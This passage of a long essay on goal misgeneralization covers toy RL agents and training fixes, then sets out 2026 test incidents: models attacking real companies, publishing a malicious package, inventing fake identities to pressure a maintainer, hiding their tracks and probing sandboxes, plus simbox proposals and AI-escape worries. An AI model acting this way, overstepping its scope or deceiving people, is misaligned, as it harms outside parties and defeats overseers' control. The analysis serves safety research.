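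Training did not require the agents to be consistent about unfamiliar pairs, but they mostly were. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. This is good evidence of stable preferences, at least in the behavioural sense. Agents that had moved on to a second object in training still favoured features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences.

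It is harder to predict which features an agent will pursue. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice was wrong, because the reward had never specified whether the target was lines or yellow things.

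These agents are poor evidence about more elaborate kinds of goal. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown an agent searching for ways to achieve an objective it represents internally. But the agent that followed the wrong partner lost points whether or not it had such an objective, and its skill at following made it lose more.

### Monsters, shields and trees

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the agent's situation by moving the coin, but Shah and colleagues also built a game in which the agent's own success changes its situation. The game is played on a 14-by-14 grid and begins with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for hitting a monster. If it is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters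 left, and apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs them. Later, the agents have often destroyed every monster, which makes shields useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields anyway, and they collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour was somewhere between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing only shields. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

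The map, rules and objects stayed the same. The agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by killing the monsters, and an agent too unskilled to do that would never have encountered it. This is a small model of self-generated shift, but it includes only the agent's effects on the world, since the agent invents nothing and training has ended. The remedy was also unusually easy, because the researchers could let the game run longer and see what happened after the agents succeeded.

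Another of their games adds continual learning. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and it learns throughout, with no separate test phase and no resets. There is room for ten trees. When n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

or one in a million if that is higher. This is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one, but with none it is only one in a million.

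At first, the agent was so bad at chopping trees that any improvement increased its reward, so training reinforced chopping as fast as possible just as much as chopping sustainably. The agent then became good enough to clear the forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave the last few trees alone. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered.

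This agent may have had the wrong goal, or it may just not have learned how trees grow back; the two are hard to tell apart in a network that turns pictures into moves. Either way, the case fits the weaker form of the fifth premise. Correct feedback eventually changed what the agent pursued, but only after the damage was done, and only in the version where the damage was reversible.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

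Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both under every distribution of situations available for training. CoinRun's training levels were ambiguous in this way. They prove that if a training method might return any agent that performs optimally in an ambiguous environment, it might return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Like their result about honesty, this one shows what is possible but not how likely it is.

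When two goals lead to the same behavior in an environment, an observer can't distinguish them there any better than the training procedure can. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in T-shaped mazes where the floor was always sand if the reward was on the left and grass if it was on the right. When the reward was on the left, the agent turned left 99.6% of the time. The researchers then set the reward's position independently of the floor, and the figure fell to 53.6%, close to chance. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and reward, stayed at 99.6%. The test showed that the first agent wasn't reliably following the reward, but Déletang and colleagues warn that finding out what an agent relies on instead can be much harder.

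The definition is too strict for the game with the monsters. Even the agents trained on short episodes sometimes earned points for eating apples, and they never earned any for a shield. The information they needed was present in training, but it had too little effect on their scores.

### Choosing the training levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) made this looser kind of ambiguity precise. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes, scoring between 0 and 1 in each. In 99% of the training mazes, the cheese is in the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner fails in the other 1%, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Practical training never reaches the exact optimum, and training that stops within 0.01 of it may produce this mouse. The first of the paper's two main theorems states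 this in general form.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. DeepMind had already chosen Adaptive Agent's tasks this way on a large scale, but its aim was to improve the agent's skill. The mouse that runs to the corner has almost no regret in most mazes, but a regret of up to 1 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. An opponent that picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore keep giving it those mazes until it learns to look for cheese. The second theorem concerns an ideal version of this training, which minimises the agent's worst regret over all possible mixtures of levels. If training gets within a small margin of that ideal, the agent's score will be within the same margin of the best possible on any later mixture of the same levels.

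Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. When levels were selected at random, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most advanced method, which used a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each maze, worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

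Developers usually won't have a program that knows the best possible score. In practice, they can substitute the best score the agent has ever achieved on that level, but this can be far too low. This happened in a game where agents need keys to open chests but earn reward only for the chests. Training levels with few keys and many chests had taught agents to hoard keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, they rarely achieved a high score, so their estimated regret was small. One of the regret-based methods then did worse than random selection.

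This method's main limit as a safeguard is that it can choose only from existing levels. When no training level distinguished the two goals, the method helped only if the program could edit ordinary levels into ones that did. It also needs a correct reward on those levels. Neither condition is likely to hold for options nobody has thought of yet.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after the original training. Their CoinRun agent observed the new levels without receiving any reward and formed two guesses about what the original reward had been for. A person could then choose between the guesses by picking a picture of an agent at the coin or one of an agent at the end of the level. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent trained to satisfy both guesses, without the person's choice, got it in 65.4%. The method is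 attractive for a system that keeps meeting new situations, but it depends on the system detecting the ambiguity and including the right goal among its guesses. The algorithm is also proprietary.

### The same failure in language models

Goal misgeneralization can happen without reinforcement learning or any change in the weights. Shah and colleagues showed DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of simple algebra, each requiring the computer to ask for the values of two unknowns. The model coped well with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up from the examples that it should ask at least one question before answering.

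Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a much closer analogue of CoinRun for modern models. The model acts as a dispatcher who chooses one of five ships for a trading run, and it could choose by profit or by the rules of a fictional charter. The researchers first trained the model on many invented documents about dispatchers who followed one principle or the other, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which both principles led to the same choice.

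When the researchers tested the models on cases where the principles conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. This supports the earlier suggestion that what a language model has read can influence which goal it learns from ambiguous training.

The effect weakened sharply when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. When most training examples fit both goals, the few that fit only one may have an outsized influence. This helped the developers in CoinRun, but here it meant that a few contrary examples counteracted 190 million tokens of reading. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes broader moral training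 will make up for flaws in later training, though the researchers caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

Talking with the altered model would not have revealed the change, because it still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a separate test, the researchers trained a different model on the ambiguous task with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, and did not let it reason before answering. Reading about the charter then made the model only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 34 when it learned from examples. Versions that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

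The most extreme result comes from models that researchers built to fail. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model played each about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero because it had learned to play Alice, who refuses them.

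Refusing is hardly a goal, so this meets Shah and colleagues' third condition only loosely. In a variation that comes closer, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. It could do this reliably only by working out the correct answer. Training on either label again made the model worse on the other.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed an idealised model that mixes a fixed set of behaviours. They proved that reinforcement learning eliminates the behaviours that earn less than the maximum reward. If two behaviours both earn the maximum, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead until the worse ones are gone. In this idealised case, training on an ambiguous task strengthens whatever bias the model began with towards one goal over another.

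Continuing to train a model after release can fail to solve the problem, even though new situations then become training data. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with questions marked with different years. Training on questions marked 2025 improved the model's performance on those but left it performing poorly on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 fixed its performance for that year but didn't improve it for 2027. The researchers had planted this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it would arise naturally, but it does show that a model can pass every round of correction and still fail on whatever comes next.

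## Claude models that treated the real internet as a simulation

Unlike the game agents, which failed in small worlds that researchers had built, several of Anthropic's Claude models failed in 2026 on the real internet, which they were never supposed to reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in hacking exercises that the company uses to test models before release.

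Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of data to retrieve. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a configuration mistake in the exercises, which an outside partner had built. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

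Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the data in its fictional target, came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it instead, downloading and altering user records. Four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same company for the target.

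The other two incidents began when a model could no longer reach its target. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was targeting a machine that shut down on schedule. The model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It then got into a third party's machine, where it read one person's private information. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, and found no other case as severe.

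### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation, so their attacks on real systems appeared to be honest mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise reported that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". If this fully explained the incidents, the remedy would be to configure the exercises properly.

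In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It had relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and now thought it should not have used this to make such strong claims about what the models believed. It instead blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

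The best evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5 with copies of itself. Anthropic showed each result that the model had received during the incident to a separate copy, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. At the time, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

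Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model had been given instructions that it was offline, which the copies had not seen. But as signs of the real internet accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. The model acknowledged it in about 88% of its answers shortly after settling on its plan, about 15% by around the 250th action, and close to 0% when it published the package.

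Questioning the model did little to stop it. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. In 56% of the cases where Mythos 5 admitted some possible harm and was then asked this question, it went back to being certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

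This complicates the argument's fifth premise, which holds that failed predictions correct wrong beliefs. Mythos 5 believed, or at least wrote, that the internet was fake, and nothing corrected it. The belief did not lead to failed predictions, because a real server and a good copy of one respond the same way. Five times, the model wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. The difference mattered mainly to the people who owned the systems. So a belief, like a value, can go uncorrected if it concerns what an action does to other people and has no bearing on whether the action succeeds.

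It is less clear whether the model was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no evidence in its reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also picked up signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The output of these tools is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

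### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic used resampling to test whether Mythos 5 behaved as it did because of its stated belief that nothing was real. It rewound a transcript to a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen and let the model continue, while another Claude model simulated the responses. If that belief was the only reason for the behaviour, clearer signs that the situation was real should have stopped it.

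Those signs changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. Anthropic rewound to just before the model committed to publishing the package. With the edited evidence, the model said the internet might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, roughly the same as before. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

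An unambiguous statement worked much better. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the server was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So the model had some reluctance to attack targets it accepted as real, but it took a blunt statement to bring this out.

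The timing of reminders also mattered. Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction.

The internal research model at first looks more careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it wrongly decided that it was inside a complete replica. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. That looks like a good value surviving in an unfamiliar situation, but when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the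 chance of its ending within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43%.

If the model's choices were closely tied to one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is nearer the truth.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote plainly that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More signs of reality therefore made no difference, but it was less likely to touch the company's systems when it saw signs that it lacked permission. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of continuations in which it did so from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Recognising the real world would not have been enough to prevent this incident, because the model also had to ask whose system it was attacking and who had agreed to that. In replays, it raised such questions 1.5% of the time.

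### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in its own hacking tests in July 2026. The internet access in these tests was deliberate. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

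In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic had reported that in its four incidents the models never worked together or tried to hide what they had done. But in the British case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent responsible altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

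In October, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. At that point the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, so they added clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated setting or asked it about the situation.

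Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with all sixteen clarifications, it continued the attack in every one of 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

This result is worse than Anthropic's, where one plain line was enough to stop the model from using its original route. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent text the model had read, whereas the British clarifications were in a long summary that was further back in the model's context with each step.

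Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, what the models said clearly differed from what they did in only three cases: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

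The researchers also collected fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the answer "simulated". In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file that showed only that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of fakery, although Mythos 5 came out that year. In 17%, it argued that attacking an outsider would be wrong and a proper exercise would never authorise it, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

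Mythos 5 partly supports Millidge's claim that judging is easier than doing. It often judged well when asked, but its judgement had little effect on what it did while working on a task.

### The conditions of the tests

Several features of these tests made bad behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The models' job was to break into computers. The testers had switched off safeguards that come with released models, and Anthropic found that its hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. UK AISI had not told its models to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

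Some of the tasks were also impossible or appeared to be. The internal research model could not reach a machine because it no longer existed. When Anthropic reran the model from that point and gave it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns. In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

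In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models stuck to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond it. That counts against the interpretation that a model was using a test as cover for its own goals. It is less reassuring about whether the models have human-compatible values, because people rely on those values most in situations that instructions don't cover. For example, a professional hired for a security exercise would not need a written rule against breaking into an unrelated company.

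### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records and did not find a single root cause. It did find milder forms of biased reasoning. In roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage, a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The rate did not rise as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded this.

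A rarer pattern looks more like the incidents. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying the website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, and some had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. In one, the model needed to buy a ticket but had no card of its own, so it used a colleague's, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox.

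Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. This resembles the cleaning robot's problem. Suppose that one model uses evidence to judge whether its surroundings are real, and another always treats them as simulated. If every training episode is simulated, both reach the right answer every time, so p, the share of episodes that could distinguish them, is zero. The idea fits the incidents well but remains a hypothesis. The behaviour became rarer during Mythos 5's training, and the hypothesis doesn't explain what Opus 4.7 did, because that model had identified its target as real.

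There is better evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. Anthropic has built "alignment environments", training tasks that reward a model for respecting boundaries. In one kind, developers make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the half-trained model averaged about 5.2. The version trained on the broader set averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

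The test used only twelve scenarios, and another model did the scoring, so the exact figures are rough. But both versions started from the same point, so comparing them is more informative than comparing different models. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments. It chose a version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls removing the environments a mistake. It also suspects that reward hacking in flawed training tasks contributed to some of the bad behaviour.

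When these models get an impossible task in training, "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" earn different rewards. A rug has the same effect for the cleaning robot.

### Testing a model that suspects a simulation

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its scope. It has since built one on an artificial internet, where an automated auditor runs the scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tests gave models ordinary software tasks that they could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Järviniemi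 and colleagues separately wrote 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

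Mythos 5 did worst of these four models on every measure, and its sandbox result suggests that the problem extends beyond hacking exercises. The absolute rates are much less reliable than this ranking. Opus 5's rate was 31% in one hacking test and 1% in the other. Some of this gap exists because Anthropic counted several kinds of harmful act, while the British figure covers only the last stage of one kind of attack. The auditor's attempts to provoke bad behaviour probably also raised Anthropic's figures.

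A model with a low attack rate can also still be willing to attack. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, never tried to deliver malicious code in the British scenarios. But like Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back. The newer models, by contrast, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might overcome the obstacles.

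In every run of Anthropic's hacking replication that led to severe harm, the model had stated that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated its whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation. The internet in the replication was in fact artificial, and there was nobody to hurt, so these runs do not show that the models would act the same way on the real internet.

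The real incident shows why testers cannot dismiss a run just because the model calls it a simulation. Mythos 5 described 72% of the results it received as part of a simulation, although it was on the real internet almost the whole time. Even if it always describes simulated systems as simulated, it is only about 1.4 times (1/0.72) as likely to do so in a simulation as in the real world. That estimate rests on a single transcript, but it suggests that the model's description does not reliably show whether it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even when the model states that the test is simulated. They note that OpenAI found signs that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the models were doing real work.

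Models can also distort a test in the opposite direction if they recognise that it checks their alignment and behave better as a result. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of the British runs. Later Claude models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about this. Anthropic's experiment with alignment environments gives some reason to credit training for the improvement, but it also measured behaviour in simulated tests.

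OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the British runs, but in 89% of the runs it said that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Either way, it acted outside its instructions. It is hard to infer from this what it would do with real results, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the original incident.

Developers can make simulations more convincing, but more capable models may get better at recognizing them, and a test that once worked can stop working on a model that keeps learning. The only perfectly realistic test is the real world, where a failure may injure someone. Anthropic has added its new scenarios to its standard tests, and it calls building tests that represent deployment an open research problem.

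The real transcripts are valuable because the systems in them were real, regardless of what the models wrote, but they cover only seven runs in Anthropic's exercises and ten in the British ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published the results of either investigation yet. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of a related document, but it drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report and did not examine the incidents independently.

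## Proposals to raise an AI in a simulated world or widen its training

Mythos 5 knew what a simulation was, so it could suspect that it was in one. In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed testing AI designs on agents that have never heard of simulations. The agents would grow up in a closed simulated society, which he calls a simbox, knowing nothing about computers or the outside world. Developers would watch how the agents treated one another as some of them gained power, then use the best design to train agents in the real world.

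*Broadening the training set for alignment* (Seth Herd, 2026) proposes that developers train language models much as they do now, but add practice at the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control. This needs no simulated society, so it is much easier to try, and Anthropic has published experiments on something close to it.

### Inside a simbox

A simbox project would go roughly like this:

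1. Developers choose a design, which covers the network's structure, how it learns and the drives it starts with.
2. They use the design to train many agents in simulated worlds with little technology.
3. They test the agents, beginning with simple tests of empathy and ending with harsh worlds in which agents compete and cooperate until one gains absolute power.
4. They compare designs by how well the agents treat others, then change the designs and try again.
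5. They use the best design to train new agents in the real world.

Power in these worlds would probably come from magic, which Cannell considers the most useful safe substitute for technology. In one possible final test, an all-powerful agent could bring everyone else back to life and give them its power, but only by sacrificing itself. A well-meaning agent might seize power to stop a worse one, so seizing power would not automatically count as failure. Cannell would look at what the agent did afterwards.

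In the simbox, the agents would live among others with many different values, rather than learn human values. A good design would produce agents that find out what those others want and help them get it. New agents with the same design would later do this for people. Cannell suggests maximising other agents' empowerment, roughly their ability to shape their own future. One critic doubted that this is as simple as it sounds, because even a crude animatronic robot can look as if it has a mind, and an AI that set out to empower it would be making a mistake. A simbox could easily fail to reveal this flaw, because its programmers decide which things have minds and may include few borderline cases.

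Cannell expects simulating minds to take most of the computing resources, since video games already generate huge landscapes with few. By his estimate, a single high-end graphics chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain but far too little memory. The efficient solution is to train many agents in parallel and have them share most of their weights, which provides a society with few extra resources. An unconvinced reviewer of the proposal worried that a world with room only for villages might make the agents less ambitious than they would be in ours.

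### An AI childhood

Kaj Sotala had earlier imagined training an AI through something like a childhood. Programmers would gradually increase its power and intelligence while telling it which of its actions were good or bad, and might give it a humanoid body. Sotala hoped that the AI would develop concepts close to human morality as it tried to earn approval. He saw two problems: the AI's values would depend heavily on those of its programmers, and the plan would work only if AI progress was slow enough to leave time for a childhood. A reader added that an AI with the abilities of a human child could start teaching itself from the internet, so people would need to find ways to supervise it faster.

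Sotala considers what happens to values when the concepts behind them change. When aeroplanes arrived, people had to decide whether owning land included the right to keep pilots out of the air above it. He guesses that they decided by consulting values they already had. A plane flying high enough does the landowner no harm, and flying would be impractical if pilots needed permission from everyone below.

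This is a more hopeful case than ice cream, because people used old values to reach a sensible answer to a new question. But landowners could object if they disliked the answer. If an AI extended its concepts on its own, faster than people could follow, it might act before anyone objected.

### What would carry over to the real world

Cannell's plan transfers only the design to the real world, and the agents that grew up in the simbox never leave it. He stressed this in an online discussion, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* A critic had objected that the real world contains simulations and a simbox does not, so reality would lie outside the training distribution. Cannell called this a type error. His example was the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It works on Wikipedia, and nobody concludes from this that it must fail on news articles,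 music or the game of Go. He added that the human genome has changed little in 2,000 years, yet love and empathy work about as well now as they did then.

This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection. Pope had argued that ancient and modern people are the results of separate training runs. Cannell in effect bases a plan on that observation, since each real agent would learn its values in the world where it will use them. Developers would still have to infer how a design will behave in reality from how it behaved in simulation.

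Suppose one design produces agents that care about other minds, and another produces agents that care about other living bodies. In a simbox where every mind has exactly one body, developers couldn't tell the two designs apart, however many such worlds they ran. The difference might show in a world where people could upload their minds to computers. The reviewer considered uploading a key test of the whole plan. Cannell agreed and thought later simboxes might include something similar, though this would be harder without computers in the simulated world.

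Comparing many designs creates a statistical problem too. Imagine that 1% of candidate designs really do produce altruistic agents and that all of these pass the tests, along with 2% of the others. The share of passing designs that are truly good is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 34%.

Harder and more varied tests would raise this share, but only if they caught bad designs that had passed the earlier ones.

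### Whether the agents would notice

Cannell thinks an agent cannot escape from a simulation if it does not know it is in one, so he would keep the agents ignorant of this in two ways. Their language would have no words for computation, simulation, or the ideas that lead up to them. The physics of their world would also keep minds separate from matter, so they could not build a computer or find a brain that explained their thoughts. He notes that people believed in some form of this separation for much of history.

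A critic replied that an advanced AI could easily guess that its world was a computation inside another. This guess could make the test unreliable, even though it would not by itself let the AI escape. An agent in a pre-industrial society might come to believe that unseen beings were watching and would reward generosity, which would be roughly true in a simbox. It might then behave well for as long as it believed this. An agent could also exploit a bug in its world's physics without having the concept of a simulation, because it could discover by trial and error that a certain action had useful effects.

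A more practical obstacle for developers in 2026 is that the leading models have read an enormous amount about computers, simulations and AI testing. Cannell had in mind AGI that learns somewhat as a brain does, from a childhood in its own world. To keep such agents ignorant of these subjects, developers would have to train them without most modern text, the source of much of current models' ability. Developers could add the text later, when training the real agents, but they would not have tested its effect on the agents' values in the simbox.

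The reviewer worried most about the trade-off between realism and containment. The simulated world has to resemble ours closely enough to test alignment fairly, but each realistic detail may help an agent work out that it is in a simulation. Cannell saw no reason for testing alignment to need more realism than testing intelligence, though he agreed that the agent being tested would need many varied agents to compete and cooperate with.

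### Large agents that discover themselves

Another participant in the discussion accepted that simulations work for small models but asked about behaviour that appears only in large ones. A larger system might be able to change parts of itself that the programmers had assumed were fixed. Once connected to the real world, it would discover the physical place where its mind was running, which its old world did not contain.

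Developers cannot train an agent not to tamper with its own mind if that mind is not part of the training world. In the cleaning robot example, this means p is zero. The participant suggested making the agents patterns within the simulated physics, so that developers could see how they respond to discovering their own minds in the world. This would make the test more informative, but it would remove one of Cannell's main safeguards, the separation of mind from matter.

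Cannell thought an AI powerful enough to worry about would probably adjust its beliefs to the new evidence. He may be right, but the question was also about what the AI would then want to do. He also replied that the plan does not require moving a trained agent out of the simulation. An agent raised outside it could learn about its hardware as it grew up, which avoids a sudden revelation. It would still be the first agent of its design to learn this, so its makers would have no simulated example of how such an agent behaves.

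Humans are a limited guide here because they learned about neurons only recently and still cannot copy themselves or rewrite much of their own brains. An AI with access to its weights might be able to do both.

### From safe conditions to dangerous ones

Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin* applies to any plan of this kind. Developers have to do their alignment work while a system is too weak or too confined to cause a catastrophe. The results then have to hold "across a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions", as the opening post of *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* puts it. If they do not hold, a powerful enough system might kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. The first use of such a system is therefore the "first critical try". One participant in that discussion added that developers may not know beforehand which try is the critical one.

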